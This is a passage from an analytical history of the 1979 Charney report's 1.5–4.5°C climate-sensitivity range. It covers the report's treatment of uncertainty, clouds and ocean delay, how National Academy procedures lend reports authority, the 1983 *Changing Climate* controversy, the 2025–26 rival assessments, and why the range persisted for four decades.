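If the uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the probable error is 0.674 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.5/0.674, or about 2.2°C. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.7°C, on either side of 3°C, from about −0.7 to 6.7°C. The same curve gives almost a 9% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cool the Earth.

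The panel wrote that it had looked for overlooked effects that could make the warming negligible or reverse it, and had not found any. None of the models gave negligible warming either.

Applying the normal curve to λ instead of to the temperature does not help either. If ±0.8 is the probable error of a λ of 1.7, there is about an 8% chance that λ is below zero. A planet with a negative λ would shed less energy as it warmed, so once disturbed it would never settle at a new temperature.

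Later in the report, the panel restated the range, saying it believed the warming "will be in the range 1.5°C to 4.5°C". This sounds like near certainty, which fits how the panel had built the range, by adding a margin to a lower and an upper bound. But Hansen recalls that Charney later said the range meant there was at least a 50% chance that the true value lay inside it.

Charney's "at least" removes the contradiction because it does not commit the panel to a particular distribution. A lopsided distribution, such as dividing by λ would suggest, could put half its probability between 1.5 and 4.5°C and almost none below zero, with much of the rest above 4.5°C. But in his explanation Charney did not say how much more than 50% he had in mind. An official who read the summary in 1979 could not have told whether the chance of a warming outside the range was one in two or one in twenty. That difference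 matters more to someone planning against a bad outcome than whether the best estimate is 2.4 or 3°C.

### Clouds

The panel called clouds "one of the weakest links" in the models. It estimated that 1% more cloud at every level would make the Earth absorb 0.9 watts per square metre less sunlight and emit 0.5 watts less infrared. The net cooling of 0.4 watts would offset a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If the effect scaled linearly, 10% more cloud would cancel the forcing.

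So the finding of appreciable warming depended on clouds not increasing by nearly that much, which the models could not establish. Manabe's group had held the clouds fixed in M1 and M3. Where modellers let clouds change, the results conflicted. High cloud over the tropics decreased in M2 but increased in H1 and H2. Modellers could adjust their rules until the simulated clouds resembled today's, but the panel warned that this did not guarantee the right response to more carbon dioxide. Rothaus had raised the same objection to the heat-transport constant in JASON's model.

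Hansen's group took another three years to separate the effects of the feedbacks in its model. By Hansen's figures, doubling carbon dioxide without feedbacks causes 1.2°C of warming. Water vapour, snow and ice raised this to 2.4°C in his model, and changes in cloud accounted for most of the difference between that and the model's total of roughly 4°C. Manabe's global model, which kept clouds fixed, gave 2.0°C, only 0.4°C less than Hansen's model without the cloud changes.

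The panel had attributed the gap between the two families of models at least partly to snow and ice. Hansen's later analysis points much more strongly to clouds. The panel was therefore right to keep its larger margin for cloud uncertainty. But the five runs gave less support for the middle of its range than they seemed to, because comparing a model that held clouds fixed with one that let them amplify the warming could not show which was closer to the truth.

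The model runs agreed more closely on the broad pattern. All of them showed the most warming at high latitudes, with a peak of 4 to 8°C in or near the polar regions. The panel declined to predict changes for particular regions, because two models could give similar averages for a band of latitude and still produce very different monsoons and rainfall.

### The delay in the oceans

To estimate how quickly the surface would warm, modellers usually assumed that only the top 70 metres or so of the ocean mattered, a layer that wind and waves keep well mixed. On that assumption, the atmosphere would adjust to a rise in carbon dioxide within about a decade.

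The panel thought the water below the mixed layer would absorb much more heat than modellers had allowed for. In the large rotating currents of the subtropics, winds push surface water together and force it down by 10 to 20 centimetres a day. This happens over more than half of the ocean's surface. Measurements of chemical tracers suggested that the intermediate water, down to about a kilometre, exchanges with the surface over several decades. Over that time, the ocean could therefore store nearly ten times as much heat as the mixed layer alone.

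Warming a square metre of ocean 70 metres deep by one degree takes about 290 million joules. Dividing that by a λ of 1.7 gives a rough estimate of a little over five years for such an ocean to complete nearly two-thirds of its warming. An ocean with ten times the heat capacity would take about 55 years. The panel expected a delay of a few decades.

During that delay, the warming people could measure would be appreciably smaller than the warming to which they had already committed themselves. The panel wrote that there might be no clear signal until the air held so much carbon dioxide that "an appreciable climate change is inevitable". Suomi drew his remark about the danger of a wait-and-see policy from this part of the report. The delay also made the slight cooling since the 1940s poor evidence against the panel's estimate, but it meant that nobody could soon test the estimate by measuring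 temperatures.

The same water would take up carbon as well as heat. The panel thought this might reduce the share of emissions that stays in the air from the usually assumed 50% to 40% or somewhat less, which would also delay the doubling of carbon dioxide.

Bony and colleagues consider the oceans probably the weakest part of the report. They credit the panel with seeing that intermediate water was important, but find that it understood little about how heat gets there and did not appreciate that the climate would need centuries to settle fully. Hansen makes the related criticism that the delay depends on climate sensitivity as well as on the ocean, and he puts it at centuries. The rough calculation above supports his first point, since the 55 years fall to 37 when λ is 2.5 and rise to just over 100 when λ is 0.9. High climate sensitivity therefore takes longer to become apparent, which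 makes the panel's warning about waiting stronger than the panel realised.

### The second assessment

In 1980 Congress ordered a comprehensive study, which gave the Academy a reason to check the estimate. William Nierenberg's committee, which ran the study, decided that the link between carbon dioxide and climate deserved early attention and asked for an update. Joseph Smagorinsky, who directed the laboratory where Manabe worked, chaired the new panel. It met three times between March and July 1981, and the Academy published its report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: A Second Assessment*, in 1982, after Charney had died.

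Manabe and Hansen had only briefed Charney's panel, but both were members of the second, along with Kirk Bryan, who built Manabe's ocean models. The second panel therefore knew the models better but was less independent of them. Members of Charney's panel reviewed the second panel's draft, as did other experts and the Academy's own review committee. This arrangement was good for catching technical mistakes, but the panel and its reviewers both included several people with a stake in the 1979 estimate.

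Smagorinsky's panel looked at several matters that Charney's group had passed over, including other greenhouse gases, airborne particles and how to detect the warming early. It also discussed at length two recent studies that had concluded that added carbon dioxide would warm the surface much less than most scientists thought. The panel judged them "flawed and incomplete", explained what it believed was wrong with them, and kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. It gave the researchers behind the two studies a chance to review its report before publication, and Smagorinsky wrote in the preface that they "remain unconvinced".

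## How Academy procedure gives a report authority, for warning or for delay

Most readers of the Charney report could not check its estimate of about 3°C, so they had to decide whether to trust the people who had seen the evidence. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Study Process*, Academy reports are credible because of the institution's reputation for independent advice, and checks at every step of a study protect that credibility. Reputation and checks usually go together, but in 1979 the Charney report had the Academy's reputation behind it even though the board that oversaw the study thought the study's procedures were poor. Four years later, a much more careful Academy study helped the government argue for waiting.

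### How the Academy makes a study today

The Academy now issues its studies jointly with the national academies of engineering and medicine, under the name National Academies. According to the National Academies (2016), their staff and board members first work out a "statement of task" with the study's sponsor, often a federal agency, and agree on the exact questions, the schedule and the cost. The executive committee of the National Research Council's Governing Board had to approve the task, work plan and budget, according to an archived National Academies account.

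Whoever drafts the statement of task has much influence over the report, because reviewers later check that the committee has answered all of it and not gone beyond it. For example, a committee asked to estimate a temperature cannot say much about coal.

Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, a study should have a sponsor or another decision maker who can act on the advice. The Academy also promises to refuse work that has a foregone conclusion or too little evidence, and to avoid projects that would require it to make value judgements. These rules protect its reputation, but they also tend to exclude studies of dangers that nobody has yet measured, which may be the ones officials most want help with.

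The staff then look for volunteers to serve on the committee. The first appointments are provisional, and the public has 20 days to comment on them, as the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* explains. This step comes from Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on outside advice to the government. Congress added the section in 1997, after a federal appeals court ruled that the whole law, including its open-meeting requirement, applied to Academy committees. Section 15 lets the committees deliberate in private. In return, the Academy must publish the names of its nominees, balance the membership and keep the sponsoring agency from controlling the work.

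The Academy treats a conflict of interest differently from a bias. A member has a conflict if some interest, usually financial, could impair their objectivity or give somebody an unfair advantage. The Academy excludes such people unless it decides that it needs them, in which case it must disclose the conflict. A strong opinion counts only as a bias, which the Academy tries to offset by appointing people who disagree. A climate modeller who has published an estimate of warming therefore has no conflict merely because a panel might reject that estimate. These rules would not automatically have kept Manabe and Hansen off the panel that reviewed Charney's number in 1981.

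Outsiders may watch a committee hear evidence, but not the members' arguments about what it means. The members revise the text until all of them can accept it. A member who still objects may publish a dissent, though few do.

Outside experts then review the draft, and the committee does not know who they are. In their guidelines, the National Academies ask these reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. A volunteer called a monitor decides whether the committee has responded adequately and may ask for more changes. The Academy's Office of Peer Review makes the final decision, and the sponsor cannot see the report until then. The drafts and reviews stay confidential even after publication.

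Once released, a consensus report is no longer only the committee's. *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) carries a standard notice at the front that such a report represents the position of the National Academies on the committee's task. This lets a few volunteers, after some months of closed debate, put the authority of an institution founded under Lincoln behind what they write.

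### Disagreement behind the scenes

In *Science on Stage* (2000), the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner explained how this arrangement produces authority. He compared an Academy report to a theatrical performance. The quarrels, early drafts and reviewers' complaints stay backstage, and the audience sees only a finished text in which "the committee" finds and recommends. A critic cannot quote one member against another or find out which sentence was a compromise, so the committee appears to speak with a single voice even if its members fought over every paragraph.

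Hilgartner's examples were three Academy studies of diet from the 1980s. In *Toward Healthful Diets* (1980), an Academy board saw no need for healthy Americans to cut down on cholesterol. Critics attacked the members' ties to the food industry, which exposed part of the backstage and badly damaged the report. Another study, of how much of each vitamin people need, never came out in its original form. The committee and its reviewers reached an impasse, and in 1985 Frank Press, who had requested the Charney report and was by then the Academy's president, refused to publish the draft.

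Committees do deliberate, and reviewers do catch mistakes. But Hilgartner argues that sound work does not persuade by itself, because outsiders cannot observe it, so an adviser also has to present itself as trustworthy. Sheila Jasanoff (2011) makes a similar argument about climate change in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*. She writes that the credibility of science depends on agreement among scientists, but "as much or more" on the persuasiveness of the people and institutions that speak for it. If the public distrusts those people and institutions, strong agreement among experts will not convince the public.

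David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that an assessment needs credibility, salience and legitimacy to influence decisions. Credibility means adequate evidence and argument, salience means relevance to a decision that somebody has to make, and legitimacy means that the people affected can see that the process was fair to their interests and beliefs. Efforts to improve one often damage another. If a committee works closely with its sponsor, for instance, its report will probably be more relevant, but outsiders may doubt its independence.

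The test shows the problems with closed consensus. Outsiders cannot tell whether the members all agreed with the text or compromised on it. The most cautious member can block any strong statement, so a danger that two members out of nine take very seriously may be mentioned only in passing. Closed meetings also protect an overbearing chairman, and people affected by the decision have to trust that someone in the room argued their case.

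Defenders of the practice reply that scientists find it easier to concede a point when nobody is reporting the conversation, and that a sponsor could pressure members if it knew who had said what. Anyone can still check the published argument against the published evidence. If the Academy printed every member's opinion instead, officials could choose the one they liked.

These are good reasons for closing the meetings but much weaker ones for sealing the drafts and reviews permanently. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts, along with the authors' responses, and governments still treat its reports as authoritative. The Academy's permanent seal may mainly harm historians, as the argument over its 1983 climate report shows.

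### The Board's complaint about the Charney study

On paper, the Charney study followed the rules of its day. In a notice at the front of the report, the Academy stated that the Research Council's Governing Board had approved the project, that members had been chosen for their competence and with regard for balance, and that a group other than the authors had reviewed the text.

The Climate Research Board, to which the panel reported, was nevertheless unhappy when it met on 18 October 1979 with Verner Suomi in the chair. Nierenberg and colleagues found a record of the meeting among William Nierenberg's papers. The board appreciated how much the group had done in so little time, but objected to the "hurried and irregular procedures" by which the Academy had organised the study. It was also annoyed that people had taken the study for a formal statement of the board's position, even though Philip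 Handler, the Academy's president, had put disclaimers in the accompanying letter. The board agreed that its members and other groups in the Research Council would in future take a fuller part.

Some of this sounds like wounded pride, since the study had bypassed most of the board's nineteen members. But the complaint also has merit, because Charney had arranged the meeting himself and the panel had spent only five days together on a question of national importance. Today the Academy would have to allow twenty days for comments on the choice of the nine panel members.

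The most quoted warning in the report, against a wait-and-see policy, comes from Suomi's foreword rather than from Charney's panel. The panel had written only that the oceans could delay a clear signal of warming. Suomi turned this into a statement about policy and signed it as chairman of the Climate Research Board, so readers could understandably mistake it for the board's position.

In his foreword, Suomi cast doubt on the government's policy of waiting, although, as Nierenberg and colleagues point out, his remarks fall far short of proposing a policy. The panel had been careful to claim no competence in policy matters, and none of its nine members had to sign the foreword.

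The panel was also less separate from the board than Suomi had hoped. Leith sat on both, and Nierenberg and colleagues count Charney as a board member too, though the report's list of board members does not include him. The panel's independence from Manabe and Hansen mattered more, because the panel could criticize their models largely without judging its own work.

The Academy's name, the members and their independence are all more likely sources of the report's authority than the procedure the study actually followed. Few people outside the board can have known how the Academy had organised the study, and those who knew most about it were the ones who complained. Officials relied on a general belief that Academy reports go through a careful process. Earlier committees had earned that belief, and because of the Academy's name, officials extended it to a study that had taken one summer.

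The White House request for a follow-up study is some direct evidence that the Academy's name carried authority. Richard Meserve of the science office sent the request to Suomi on 5 October 1979, mainly to learn how far off the problem was. The office had not yet examined the Charney report, so the report's contents can hardly have prompted the request. However, the energy legislation then before Congress would have been reason enough for it.

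Still, *Energy and Climate* had carried the Academy's name in 1977 with less effect. Climate researchers had brushed aside JASON's physicists as outsiders, but they could not do that to Charney or Arakawa. Not all of them accepted the result. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, many thought the models were too incomplete to represent the real world, but they had to argue with the report rather than ignore it. Most plausibly, the Academy's name won officials' attention, and the members, with their partial independence, made the report hard for specialists to dismiss.

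By the standards of Cash and colleagues, the Charney report was credible and highly relevant. The board had liaison members from the departments of energy, defence and state, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and both houses of Congress, so the findings could easily reach policymakers. But the report had little legitimacy, because no farmer, coal miner or citizen of a low-lying country had any part in it. This did little harm in 1979, because the panel made no policy recommendations. Who took part mattered more once the Academy began to advise on policy.

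### The advice to wait in 1980

Within nine months of the Charney meeting, Press, who had requested the study, was arguing against alarm. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had drafted a report on carbon dioxide, and on 14 April 1980 Press wrote to its chairman, Gus Speth, that the draft greatly overstated the dangers and understated the uncertainty. With the country already in distress over energy, inflation and foreign affairs, he thought it "a serious disservice to the public" to spread concern about hazards still so speculative. The council revised its report and did not publish it until January 1981, well after Congress had passed the Energy Security Act, which subsidized synthetic fuel.

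Press's position was consistent with the Charney panel's report. The panel had estimated the warming but said that nobody could yet adequately project what it would mean for society. An official could therefore accept the whole report and still call the hazards speculative, but only by giving little weight to the panel's point about the oceans.

Four days after Press's letter, an Academy panel gave similar advice. Press and Senator Ribicoff had both asked the Academy to consider the economic and social effects as well as the physics. The Climate Research Board asked Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who later won a Nobel Prize, to lead a panel that included Revelle, Smagorinsky, William Nierenberg and the ecologist George Woodwell. They wrote in a letter to Handler that carbon dioxide would pose very difficult and divisive questions for every country, and that nobody yet knew enough to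 answer most of them. But they believed that "we can learn faster than the problem can develop".

The philosopher of science Ed Levy quotes parts of the letter in *Nathaniel Rich's Losing Earth and the Role of William Nierenberg*. Most of the panel wanted the government to concentrate on research for the time being, "with as low political profile as possible", and stressed that this was "both a technical and a political judgment". They also recorded another view on the panel, that more research would not fundamentally change the picture and that the need for preventive measures was already apparent and urgent.

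The letter was more candid than the usual Academy report, because the panel labelled its advice as judgement and told the reader that it was divided. Closed deliberation can therefore produce a report that discloses disagreement. But the letter is a poor test of whether such candour weakens a panel's authority, because according to Levy it did not circulate widely.

The majority's case depended on how people would learn. If that meant watching thermometers, the case was undermined because the oceans delay warming. People might learn faster from better models and better economics. The range for climate sensitivity stayed the same for four decades, but projections of future emissions improved considerably within three years, in the Academy's next report.

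### *Changing Climate*

The study that Congress ordered in the Energy Security Act of June 1980 had to cover the economy and society as well as the climate, and the Academy had three years to complete it. William Nierenberg chaired the nine-member Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee, which included two economists, Schelling and William Nordhaus of Yale, as well as Revelle, Smagorinsky and Woodwell. The committee lost most of a year waiting for money, then published the nearly 500-page *Changing Climate* in October 1983.

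This study was not rushed. The members divided the subject among themselves and commissioned further papers. Revelle held a workshop on sea level, where specialists concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years, even under extreme assumptions. Sixteen outside scientists reviewed the draft, as did the members of the supervising board.

The chapter on emissions by Nordhaus and Gary Yohe was an advance on earlier forecasts, including JASON's, which had mostly assumed that fossil fuel use would keep growing at a constant rate. Nordhaus gave low, medium and high values to the factors that determine growth, such as population, productivity and how easily people can replace carbon fuels with others. He then ran a model with many combinations of these values to estimate how probable each level of carbon dioxide was. In the average case, the concentration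 reached 600 parts per million, about double the pre-industrial level, around 2070. JASON's constant growth rate had put this at 2035. Nierenberg and colleagues note that the later date is in line with the IPCC's 2007 projections.

Individual members or small groups answered for the chapters, as in *Energy and Climate*, and the committee as a whole endorsed only a ninety-page synthesis. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, wrote the synthesis with some editing by William Nierenberg. The committee described itself as "deeply concerned" about changes of such a size and warned that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". But it did not believe the evidence justified steps away from fossil fuels. It recommended more research, including on alternative fuels, and suggested that other greenhouse gases might be easier to control first.

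By coincidence, the EPA had published its own report two days earlier, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes. The EPA's analysts expected warming of 2°C by about 2040 and more than 5°C by 2100.

| | EPA report | *Changing Climate* |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | by 2060 | around 2070, in the average case |
| Rise in sea level | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 | about 70 cm over the next century |
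| Near-term energy policy | Only a ban on coal and shale oil would have much effect, and it was not feasible | No change in fuel use yet |
| Main recommendation | Research, especially on adapting to warming | Research, including on alternative fuels |

The two dates for a doubling are only about ten years apart, so much of the difference in tone had other causes, including the EPA's somewhat higher figure for climate sensitivity. The reports hardly differed on policy. The EPA estimated that even a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would only have cut the warming from 5 to 3.5°C.

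The Reagan administration nevertheless used *Changing Climate* to argue that the EPA had exaggerated. Smagorinsky, who had written on climate models for the Academy's committee, said in a speech that the EPA had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". The *New York Times* printed the Academy's executive summary almost word for word. The government could set aside a warning from its own agency by citing a more respected institution.

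*Changing Climate* had most of what the Climate Research Board had found lacking in the Charney study, including time, broad expertise and a long list of reviewers. It also had a formal request from Congress. These advantages gave the report more authority but did not push its advice towards either action or delay, and an administration that preferred to wait found the report very useful.

### Whether the chairman shaped the 1983 report

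Historians disagree about how the committee reached its conclusions. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008) that scientists had been moving towards a consensus for action around 1980 and that William Nierenberg, the committee's chairman, worked against it. In their account, he framed the synthesis around the two economists' views and played down the natural scientists' concerns, partly for political reasons. Oreskes and Conway made him a central figure in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), their book about scientists who cast doubt on inconvenient findings.

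Nierenberg and colleagues replied in 2010 that the synthesis was what the whole committee believed. All three had a strong personal interest in the answer, since Nicolas Nierenberg's co-authors are the chairman's daughter, Victoria Tschinkel, and her husband, Walter. The article mentions none of these family ties. Their argument deserves the same hearing as anyone else's, but they chose which documents to quote from a large archive.

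Some of their corrections are hard to rebut. Suomi asked Nierenberg to lead the board's work on carbon dioxide in October 1979, a year before Reagan's election, and the board made him chairman of the new committee in September 1980. Both events came before his role in Reagan's transition team, which Oreskes and her co-authors had suggested made him a natural choice as chairman. Congress had asked for an assessment of economic and social effects, so bringing in economists need not have been an attempt to dilute the science. Oreskes and her co-authors also quoted him as saying that carbon dioxide was not particularly different from other disturbances, but in context he was commenting on how hard it is to forecast climate.

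Another charge was that the chairman had inserted, without evidence, a statement that the warming was more likely to be in the lower half of the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C. Nierenberg and colleagues trace the statement to a subcommittee under Gunter Weller, which had compared the temperature record with estimates of past carbon dioxide. Weller's group reasoned that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 3°C of warming if the pre-industrial concentration was well below 300 parts per million and nothing else had interfered. The chairman did not invent this inference, though it depended heavily on those two conditions.

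The preface supports the defence's claim that the members agreed to the synthesis. In it, the chairman wrote that all of them could "wholeheartedly and responsibly endorse" its general conclusions and that no major dissent had emerged. John Perry, the Academy official who ran the staff work for both this committee and Charney's panel, wrote to Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection. Scientists of such standing, he added, "are not easily cowed". Perry was defending his own work 24 years later, but nobody has identified a member who protested in 1983, though any of them could easily have done so.

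The reviews are less decisive. Oreskes and her co-authors relied on one from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who complained that the draft left an impression of "let's cool it" and asked for a strong statement in favour of nuclear power. Nierenberg and colleagues found that most of the other reviewers thought the synthesis clear and balanced, and one critic wanted it to do more to calm extreme fears. But they could not find the draft the reviewers had read or the committee's response, so nobody can say what the reviews changed. They could read the reviews only because copies had survived in the archive of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which the chairman had directed.

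The defence is weaker on where the policy advice came from. Nierenberg and colleagues argue that the economists' chapters could not have contradicted the scientists' chapters, because each covered only its own topic. If so, the chapters on ice, oceans and carbon could not have shown that it was too early to move away from fossil fuels. That judgement required weighing the cost of acting against the cost of waiting, and Levy identifies Schelling's chapter as its main source. The committee had left social effects to Schelling alone, and his chapter had no references.

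An exchange in March 1982 suggests how this could happen without any scheming. Leonard Machta, a government atmospheric scientist, worried that a chapter on policy would raise more questions in Congress than it settled. According to the minutes, he was reassured that the committee would look at options but make no recommendations. At the same meeting, the members agreed that talk of mitigation was premature, apparently without seeing that this was itself a recommendation to wait. As Levy argues, scientific evidence alone cannot settle how much more science a government needs before it acts.

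Schelling's letter of 1980 also records a dissent, which Nierenberg and colleagues leave out when they quote the letter's reassuring conclusion. The panel did not name the dissenter, but Woodwell is the obvious candidate. In July 1979 he had joined Revelle, MacDonald and Keeling in a report to the Council on Environmental Quality, which warned that time for preventive policies was running out. Woodwell and Revelle also served on the 1983 committee, whose synthesis contains no minority view. They may have changed their minds, or they may have found the text's expressions of concern strong enough to accept. Revelle's remarks at meetings in 1982 suggest that he had changed his mind, because he had become fairly relaxed about farming and the ice sheet. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right for Woodwell.

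The family is probably right that the chairman did not impose a report on unwilling colleagues. The consensus for action that he is supposed to have obstructed was also thin in 1980, since JASON's members and Charney's had agreed about warming and had proposed no policy. But the critics are right on the larger point, that the Academy lent scientific authority to a political judgement. Schelling's panel had said openly that it was making such a judgement, and three years later the Academy gave much the same advice without saying that it was political.

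The chairman's later actions prove little about his motives in 1983, but they show how useful the report remained. In 1984 he helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, which in 1989 issued a report disputing the danger of global warming. That year he wrote in a letter to *Science* that somebody had put forward *Changing Climate* at the White House meeting where the institute's report was discussed. Opponents of delay have also used the book to support their case. The journalist Nathaniel Rich wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2018 that it had called for immediate action, but Levy shows that he misread it. The Academy's rules now forbid it to revise or withdraw an old report on the grounds that the science has moved on, so both the Charney report and *Changing Climate* remain on its website for anyone to cite.

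### Rival assessments in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Energy Department released a climate assessment that had almost none of the Academy's safeguards. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five authors known for disputing mainstream conclusions about climate change: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good.

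In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, based largely on assessments by the IPCC, the Academy and the government's own climate research programme. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks. On the day the Energy Department released its report, the EPA announced that it planned to rescind the finding.

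The report was written in about four months, and nobody outside the government reviewed it before it appeared. It put the decline of Arctic sea ice since 1980 at about 5%, but linked to data for the Antarctic. The Arctic figure is about 40%. A competent reviewer would probably have caught this. A group of 85 climate scientists wrote a 434-page rebuttal, and when the Associated Press asked researchers for their opinions, 53 of the 64 who answered were critical and 7 were favourable.

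Wright said he had not told the authors what to conclude, and there is no reason to doubt him. But the panel was so small and uniform that the choice of members settled most of the outcome. The Academy's rules on balance and the Federal Advisory Committee Act both exist for that reason. Two environmental groups sued under the act, and the department disbanded the panel in September but did not withdraw the report. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law by failing to open the meetings or balance the membership. The same act allows an Academy committee to deliberate in private, but only because the committee meets the other conditions in Section 15.

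Meanwhile, in August 2025, the Academy announced its own fast review of the evidence on greenhouse gases. On 17 September, while the EPA was still taking public comments on its proposal, the Academy published *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*. The committee concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger.

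This review took about six weeks from announcement to release, nearly as quick as the Charney study, though it went through the modern steps of committee selection and outside review. The bigger departure was that no agency had asked for it. The Academy chose the question and paid for the work from its own funds. That protected the committee from an unfriendly sponsor but made it easier for opponents to portray the review as an intervention in a political fight. Because no official had asked for the review, none had committed to taking its answer seriously.

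The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026. Its proposal had drawn on the Energy Department's report to attack the science, but the agency based the final decision mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act, arguing that Congress had never authorised it to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change. The Academy's review and the scientists' rebuttal may have helped make the scientific argument too risky to defend in court. They could not affect the legal argument, which depends on the statute's wording rather than on what the gases do to the climate.

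## Why the sensitivity range stayed the same for four decades

The IPCC repeated the Charney panel's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in four of its first five assessments. The exception was in 2007, when it raised the lower end to 2°C, but it returned to 1.5°C in 2013. The 2021 assessment was the first to narrow the range at both ends, to 2.5 to 4°C, and its best estimate was still the Charney panel's 3°C.

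The rough estimate stayed the same over those decades even though modellers gained far faster computers, and satellites began to measure how much energy the Earth absorbs and emits. Some sociologists of science concluded that the range lasted because people needed a number they could share. That is partly correct, but the range also lasted because it was about right.

### What the range was supposed to mean

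| Assessment | Range | Best estimate | Meaning of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | near 3°C | A "probable error"; at least an even chance, as Charney later explained it |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | A judgement that the true value was unlikely to lie outside |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | The same judgement |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | none | "Likely" |
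| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | about 3°C | "Likely", a chance of more than 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none | "Likely", a chance of at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | "Likely", with a 90% range of 2–5°C |

The IPCC chose 2.5°C in 1990 more for convenience than as an estimate. Most of the scientists involved preferred not to name a single value, but the IPCC needed one to illustrate the effects of different emissions. According to Skeptical Science, a website that answers common objections to climate science, the IPCC kept the figure in 1995. Yet the IPCC (2007) presented its best estimate of 3°C as an advance, and wrote that it had not been possible to give a best estimate before.

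In 2013 the IPCC dropped its best estimate, citing in a footnote a "lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies". Several new studies had calculated low sensitivity values from the warming observed so far, whereas models and evidence from past climates still pointed to about 3°C. Making Science Public's *Just one number*, a blog post from the day of the release, collected the reactions. The sceptical writer Marcel Crok accused the IPCC of hiding good news, assuming that a new best estimate would have been lower. The post suggested that the IPCC should perhaps never have published a single figure, because it makes politicians' choices look simpler than they are. But officials cannot tell from a range alone which part of it is more probable.

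The range was the same in 2013 as in 1979, but the IPCC claimed more confidence in it than Charney had, a change that comparing the ranges alone would miss. On a normal curve, Charney's even chance that the sensitivity lay within the range implied a standard deviation of 2.2°C, whereas the IPCC's 66% chance implied about 1.6°C.

Rounding helped keep the range the same. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, points out that the IPCC states climate sensitivity to the nearest half degree. New evidence could therefore move a bound by a fifth of a degree without changing the published figure.

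### A number that different groups could share

*Anchoring devices in science for policy* (van der Sluijs et al., 1998) argued that the range had become an "anchoring device". Scientists kept the same numbers while changing what they took them to mean. The range could summarise model results or expert opinion, or describe the Earth itself, and each group could use it without settling which it meant.

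Lahn explains how this worked in *Boundary Objects*. Modellers first used sensitivity to compare models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each and seeing how much it warmed. In assessments for governments, it became shorthand for how serious climate change would be. Officials came to treat it as a measurable property of the planet, which created demand for more precise measurements. Bert Bolin, who had sat on Charney's panel and by then chaired the IPCC, made the range one of his main messages to governments at the first conference of the UN climate convention, in Berlin in 1995.

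The range could stay the same without anyone acting in bad faith. A committee that changes a well-known number has to explain why, and governments may take even a small revision as a sign that the science is unsettled. If the new evidence is ambiguous, it is easier to leave the number alone.

The models of the time gave the IPCC some reason to reconsider. In 1989 John Mitchell and colleagues at the British Meteorological Office changed how their model represented clouds, and its warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide fell from 5.2°C to 1.9°C. Changing one uncertain part of the model had changed its estimate by more than the width of the consensus range. The 17 models surveyed for the 1995 assessment averaged 3.8°C, yet the IPCC's best estimate remained 2.5°C. The Earth had warmed less than the more sensitive models implied, which was an argument for an estimate below the models' average,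 but researchers were only beginning to account for the cooling effect of industrial haze.

Anchoring could also have affected the evidence itself. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) considers whether modellers discarded plausible models out of "aversion to a model's climate sensitivity being outside an accepted range". Forster and colleagues also write that modelling groups may retune or abandon outlying models before publishing results. If so, later models agreed with Charney's range partly because their builders knew the range.

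This effect cannot have been very strong, at least recently. Sherwood and colleagues report that sensitivities ran from 2.1 to 4.7°C in one generation of models and from 1.8 to 5.6°C in the next, and modellers determined to conform would not have published the second set.

### The case that the range was about right

If the true value is near 3°C, good new evidence will keep producing a range centred on 3°C. The 2021 range lies inside Charney's. Sherwood and colleagues put the chance that sensitivity is between 1.5 and 4.5°C at 93% in their main calculation, and at 82% or more under any alternative assumptions they considered plausible. Charney's panel had claimed only "at least 50%", which in hindsight was too modest.

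The 2013 episode also gives some support for caution. If the IPCC had trusted the studies of recent warming, it would have lowered its best estimate, and later work showed that those studies had probably underestimated sensitivity.

But a range this wide can easily last. According to a paper by climate scientists quoted in Science of Doom (2017), a climate physics blog, people could emit about twice as much carbon dioxide for a given temperature target if sensitivity were 1.5°C rather than 4.5°C. The bottom of the range was also too low. Sherwood and colleagues find almost no chance of a sensitivity below 1.5°C and less than a 5% chance of one below 2°C. For decades, anyone who hoped for mild warming could quote a consensus figure that later evidence made very hard to defend.

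### Three kinds of evidence

Sherwood's 25-member group began its work under the World Climate Research Programme after a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany. They asked what would have to be true for sensitivity to be very low or very high, rather than what values the models gave, and used three kinds of evidence.

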